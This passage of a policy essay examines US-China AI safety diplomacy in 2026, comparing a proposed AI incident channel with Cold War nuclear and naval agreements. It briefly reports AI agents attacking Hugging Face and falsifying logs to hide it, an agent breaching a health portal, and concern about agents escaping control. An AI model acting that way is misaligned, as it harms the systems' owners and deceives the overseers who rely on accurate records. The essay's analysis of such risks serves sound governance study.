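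Supporters of regulation have started to argue that rules would help the United States compete with China. In Business Standard's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026), a scholar of international relations and technology contends that uncontrolled AI threatens the United States more than Chinese progress does. The article cites an Anthropic report on foreign users, some based in China, Russia and Iran, who had used Claude for cyber operations, surveillance and weapons development. If an American model can help a rival attack the United States, safeguards on that model protect national security even when they slow its developer. Trump's response to this argument may depend on whether he considers a rival's misuse of American AI more dangerous than losing the lead.

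### Delay in Europe and new rules in China

The European Union has also relaxed its rules, by postponing them. From August 2026, its AI Act was due to impose duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff. An amending law that took effect in July postponed most of these duties to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. The European Commission had argued that technical standards were not ready and that companies needed simpler rules to compete. The duties will apply on the new dates unless lawmakers act again, whereas the American federal duties will return only if somebody writes new ones. The EU's separate obligations for developers of large general-purpose models already apply.

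China has added rules during the race, contrary to Trump's claim that it has none. In 凤凰网's *涉AI，特朗普最新表态* (2026), a Global Times article on a Chinese news site, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University points to special rules for humanlike AI and for AI agents. She says American companies, by contrast, treat AI as a winner-takes-all contest and argue that regulation holds back innovation. She was speaking to a state newspaper, which had good reason to present China as the responsible power. Many Chinese rules also serve political control, and requiring a chatbot to be censored does not make it harder to misuse for a cyberattack. But Chinese companies must follow these rules while competing with American ones, so a government that fears losing the race can still regulate when it considers the purpose important enough.

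## Safety agreements between rivals, from nuclear accidents to AI incidents

A government can regulate AI developers in its own country but not those in a rival country, where an accident could still damage the first country's networks. Rivals can cover developers in both countries only by agreeing on shared rules. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on such rules for nuclear weapons and warships in the early 1970s, and the agreements outlasted the détente that produced them. The United States and China have so far agreed on much less about AI.

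### The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents

While they negotiated limits on nuclear missiles, American and Soviet officials formed two smaller groups. One worked on improving the hotline between the capitals and the other on how to exchange information after a nuclear incident. The second group's work led to an agreement that both governments signed on 30 September 1971. Under the text in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), each side promised to:

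- maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons, and improve them as it thought necessary;
- notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war;
- notify the other immediately if its warning systems detected unidentified objects, or if something interfered with those systems, and this could lead to war;
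- announce in advance any missile launch that would leave its territory in the other's direction.

The agreement has no end date but doesn't provide for inspections. Each government decides for itself whether an event is dangerous enough to report.

The arrangement survived the collapse of détente. In September 1987, the two governments added permanent offices for exchanging notices under the *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987).

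It is harder to tell whether they always kept their promises. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles. The agreement appears to have covered such events, but there is no public evidence that Moscow told Washington. Soviet officials could have argued that no risk of war arose because the duty officer recognised the false alarm in time. The public learned of the episode only after the Cold War. A state can break a duty to report without being noticed, because the other side may not know that anything happened.

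### The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea

American and Soviet warships often followed and harassed each other during the 1960s, and some collided. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to FAS. The heads of the two navies signed an agreement in Moscow in May 1972. It required captains to keep clear of each other's ships and banned mock attacks, such as aiming guns at them. Each side also had to give three to five days' notice of actions that might endanger ships or aircraft, send information about incidents through naval attachés and attend a yearly review, according to FAS. In 1973 the two sides extended the ban on mock attacks to each other's civilian ships.

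The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan tested the Incidents at Sea Agreement within a decade of its signing. In April 1980, three months after President Carter ended sales of strategic technology to Moscow, the American ship *Harlan County* was watching Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. The US Navy claimed that Soviet ships and aircraft broke the agreement's rules six times in eight days, and it reported two more incidents from later that month. Navy officials protested to the Soviet naval attaché. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the agreement's yearly review, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022).

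The agreement had not prevented the dispute, but it gave the Americans specific rules to cite and a person to complain to. The two navies were still holding the review in May 2021, seven years after Russia seized Crimea, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

The way the navies negotiated the agreement probably helped it last. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, says they needed only two nine-day sessions because naval staffs discussed practical matters and stayed out of the political limelight. Compliance was also easy to observe, since a captain could see whether a Soviet destroyer had kept its distance. Neither navy gained much from collisions, so each had reason to follow the rules even when relations were bad.

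The United States has had less success with China. In January 1998 the two countries agreed to consult regularly on maritime safety, but the agreement included no detailed rules for captains and pilots. When an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, China held the American crew for 11 days.

### When states help a rival make its weapons safer

Reporting an accident requires less trust than helping a rival prevent one. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined when the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, post-Soviet Russia, China and Pakistan. One of his main examples is the permissive action link, a lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code.

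Ding found that sharing nuclear safety technology depended on its complexity as well as on politics. In the early 1960s, American officials could explain the basic idea of locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, and Soviet engineers could then build their own. More advanced safety systems depend on the weapon's design, so scientists from both countries have to work closely together and may reveal secrets. American and Russian weapons laboratories built enough trust to do this after the Cold War. American and Chinese laboratories began working together in the 1990s but stopped amid accusations of Chinese espionage. Pakistan mostly received simpler help, partly because its officials feared that American experts would learn too much about its arsenal.

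RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the example of the nuclear locks to AI, suggesting that the United States may again want to protect itself by making a competitor safer. Some AI safety methods resemble the simple lock. For example, a developer can explain how it isolates an agent during a test without handing over the agent. Jointly testing a rival's most advanced model would be more like working on its warheads.

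*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) sorts possible projects by whether they would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give one side a chance to do harm. It finds that shared technical protocols and methods for verifying commitments may be suitable for cooperation.

The United States and China also partly agree about the risks of AI. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 American and Chinese documents from governments and companies in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy, and strong overlap on the need to tell users how AI systems work. But they collected the documents in April 2024, before Trump repealed Biden's AI order, which was one of their main American sources. Similar policy wording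 also does not show that either government would accept a limit to reassure the other.

### From Woodside to Lima

In November 2023 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, where their governments held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI. They authorised further talks between officials, which opened in Geneva in May 2024. The Los Angeles Times, citing four people who attended, reports that the large American delegation wanted to discuss AI escaping human control. The Chinese officials dismissed that risk as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap.

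When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. China's official summary made the same point. KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024) reports that China had never said this before. Xi criticised American export controls at the same meeting but did not make the statement depend on them.

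The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It leaves both countries free to use AI to detect missiles or to advise a president during a crisis, when bad advice could be almost as dangerous as an automatic launch. Neither government can inspect the other's command systems to check compliance. Both leaders probably gave up little by agreeing to the statement, because neither had an obvious reason to let a machine make that decision.

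The American side has some support in domestic law. Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. The wider talks had no such legal support. Sullivan says that he urged Trump's incoming team to continue them, but that the team did not seem particularly interested.

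### How Mythos revived the talks

In spring 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company withheld it from general release. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over Mythos in Washington and Beijing had prompted discussions about an emergency channel before Trump visited China in May.

Mythos made the danger that American officials had described in Geneva much less theoretical. It also showed China how far ahead the best American developers were. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, said the model had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". A government that expects its rival to build the most powerful systems first has more reason to want a warning when one of them fails. This may partly explain China's interest in an emergency channel, though Xi and his foreign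 minister had already seemed to favour one in 2023.

The May summit produced no public commitment on AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) covers aircraft, farm goods, rare earths and Iran but does not mention AI.

### What the leaders agreed in September

The U.S. and Chinese governments both published accounts of Xi's visit to Washington in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com staff article, quotes both. According to both accounts, the countries will exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and establish "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said the next exchange would happen by November, while China's State Council called them the AI Dialogue and said it would happen in November.

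The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry replied only that it "respects the US side's wording" and that everyone could discuss the matter further. The disagreement is minor, but it shows that the White House can describe something as agreed when China has only declined to object. This is a reason for caution about American claims with no matching Chinese text.

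Before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had discussed AI agents that escape control and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). But the White House text does not limit the channel to these incidents, define any others or name the agencies that will run it. It also gives no opening date and does not specify what each side must share, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out.

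China's foreign ministry also said the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communications. That could help if an AI system caused a military incident, but the ministry gave few details. Trump made clear he would not share much about the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

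### What Bessent said after Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, three days after Washington issued its rule against large-scale renting of AI chips to Chinese companies. The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. He described it in three ways, which AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes:

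- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

Under the first of these versions, the Pentagon might have to give up the autonomous weapons that its directive currently allows. Under the third, a general could order an operation and leave every later decision to machines. Nobody has defined "major" or said how much a person must do to be "involved". Bessent runs the Treasury, which does not control military weapons.

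According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the meeting. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) sets Bessent's account beside the closest Chinese wording, a report by the state news agency Xinhua that Xi had told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". This is compatible with Bessent's account, but it is a general aim and does not mention military decisions.

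Trump announced "joint guardrails" at a press conference and told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). He did not describe any of them, and in the same interview he ruled out regulation that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value".

| Subject | American account | Chinese account | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use (2024) | Written statement | Written summary making the same point | That both governments said it, but not what their command systems do |
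| AI dialogue (September 2026) | Written, with an exchange by November | Written, with an exchange in November | Whether officials announce meetings and results |
| Incident channel (September 2026) | Written agreement to set one up | Written agreement to set one up | Whether the governments name offices and publish procedures |
| Humans in military decisions (November 2026) | Bessent's spoken account | A general call for human control of AI | Only what officials have said |
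| "Joint guardrails" (November 2026) | Trump's remarks | A written pledge to cooperate more on AI | Nothing until someone publishes a text |

### What "strategic stability" commits them to

In May the two leaders agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" based on fairness and reciprocity. In September the White House repeated the phrase and added "respect" to those two principles. In its account of the November meeting, China said the two sides would develop an action plan for this relationship, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

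In Cold War arms control, strategic stability had a fairly precise meaning. A nuclear balance was stable if neither side could gain by striking first, even in a crisis. Negotiators could use that idea to decide which missiles to limit. Trump and Xi do not use the term that way in their statements, which do not mention particular weapons, set deadlines or say what happens if one side believes the other has behaved badly.

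The phrase therefore commits both governments to an aim but forbids no specific act. Washington issued its chip rental rule after endorsing the phrase twice, and China threatened countermeasures. Each could claim that it was honoring the phrase, since either can decide what counts as fair or reciprocal. Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin's "constructive strategic partnership" of 1997 was similarly vague, and a year later Congress tightened the rules on satellite exports. The action plan could give the new phrase more substance if it sets out specific duties.

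### How an incident notice would travel

For the incident channel to work, several people would have to act before anyone in Beijing or Washington received a warning:

1. The developer discovers that its system has caused or may cause serious harm.
2. It reports the incident to its own government.
3. Officials decide whether the incident is serious enough to tell the other country.
4. They decide what they can reveal about the system and the damage.
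5. They send the notice to an office that can receive it at any hour.
6. The other government judges whether to believe it, then warns whoever needs to act.

The developer might not know what has happened. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA. By OpenAI's account, the attack ended on 13 July, but the company did not identify its agents as the likely source until 20 July. An emergency channel would not have helped during that week, because nobody in the US government could have reported what OpenAI did not know.

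Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require large AI companies to disclose serious incidents. The United States has no general federal requirement to do so. The California and New York laws give developers days to report to the state, which is slow for a cyberattack that spreads in minutes. The state would then have to pass the information to the federal government.

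The two governments have not agreed on which incidents count. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face attack would meet Triolo's standard but might not meet Chan's. An OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government health portal affected neither the United States nor China, so Washington might not have had to tell Beijing about it under either standard.

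If the threshold for sending a notice were too low, officials would send so many routine ones that recipients might overlook an important one. With a high threshold, officials would use the channel so rarely that they might not know how to operate it in an emergency. The 1971 agreement partly avoided this by also covering planned missile launches, which gave officials ordinary messages to exchange in quiet periods.

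Officials could withhold a notice to protect secrets, even when the incident clearly qualifies. A useful warning might reveal which model failed, how it got past its safeguards and which weakness it exploited. The other side's intelligence services could use that information to attack. Officials could leave out the technical details, but the recipient would then find it harder to protect its own systems. Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

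Someone also has to answer when the other side calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Triolo suggests having dedicated technical staff take the calls, perhaps at existing AI safety institutes. They might be more willing than ministers to talk during a political dispute, as naval officers were in 1980. But Melanie Sisson of Brookings argues that if an incident affected nuclear command systems, the message should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

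Finally, the recipient has to believe the warning. Sisson separates accidents from deliberate attacks using AI, but from the outside they can look the same. A government could blame its own attack on a runaway agent, or the victim of a genuine accident could suspect a government of doing so. After a collision at sea, by contrast, both captains know which ships were there. AI developers could make a notice more believable by keeping records that agents cannot alter and letting outside experts examine them. The September texts do not require such records or outside examination.

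### Doubts in Washington and Beijing

American critics fear that China will use safety talks to gain concessions. Remler told the Los Angeles Times that the administration needs "clear-eyed expectations" about what it can achieve. The newspaper describes a pattern in which Beijing presents itself as the weaker party and gets easier terms. It cites China's entry into the World Trade Organization and its cybersecurity talks with the Obama administration, which Washington now believes put American companies at a disadvantage.

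This objection is stronger against limits on AI development than against an incident channel. If both sides have to report the same kinds of accident, China gains no advantage from having weaker models. The United States might have to report more often because its systems are more advanced, but it would also learn about Chinese accidents it might otherwise miss.

Others doubt that the two countries can agree on anything important while they race. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a public discussion that the modest results of September may be close to the most the relationship can support. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. He still thinks talking could help both governments understand the risks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University also thinks the most realistic aim is a conversation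 about how each country views the risks.

Bessent answered the objection about competition by saying that the United States had to stay ahead in AI, but that keeping people involved in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition". But the two issues are connected. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI so that they can decide and act faster than an enemy. Waiting for a person to approve each decision can reduce that advantage, and commanders in both countries may be reluctant to accept the delay unless they know the other side will too. Liao warns that, without clear limits, officers under pressure will come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

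In Geneva, Chinese officials treated American talk of AI risk as part of an effort to hold China back, and the new chip rule gives them another reason to think so. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University, who considered the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year, told The Straits Times that it would not change Washington's decision to compete. Supporters of the channel can reply that it does not limit China's models or require China to accept the chip controls. Xi evidently sees some value in the channel, since he was still discussing AI with Trump three days after the rule came out.

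Chip controls dominated the talks in Geneva. But Xi accepted the Lima statement even while complaining about the controls, and in Shenzhen he pledged more cooperation on AI despite a new restriction. A duty to disclose serious accidents would be a harder test of his willingness to cooperate, especially if Beijing thought Washington might use the information to design more controls.

The talks also depend heavily on Trump and Xi themselves. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that their countries would never have a problem while the two of them were in charge, The Straits Times reports. They are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, but Trump has only about two years left in office. The 1972 agreement gave naval officers a yearly meeting that did not require their leaders to be friends. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, likewise want Washington and Beijing to get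 into the habit of discussing AI before an emergency. Until officials have regular meetings and a staffed office for incidents, the channel could lapse if the next president shows as little interest in it as Trump's team first showed in Biden's talks.
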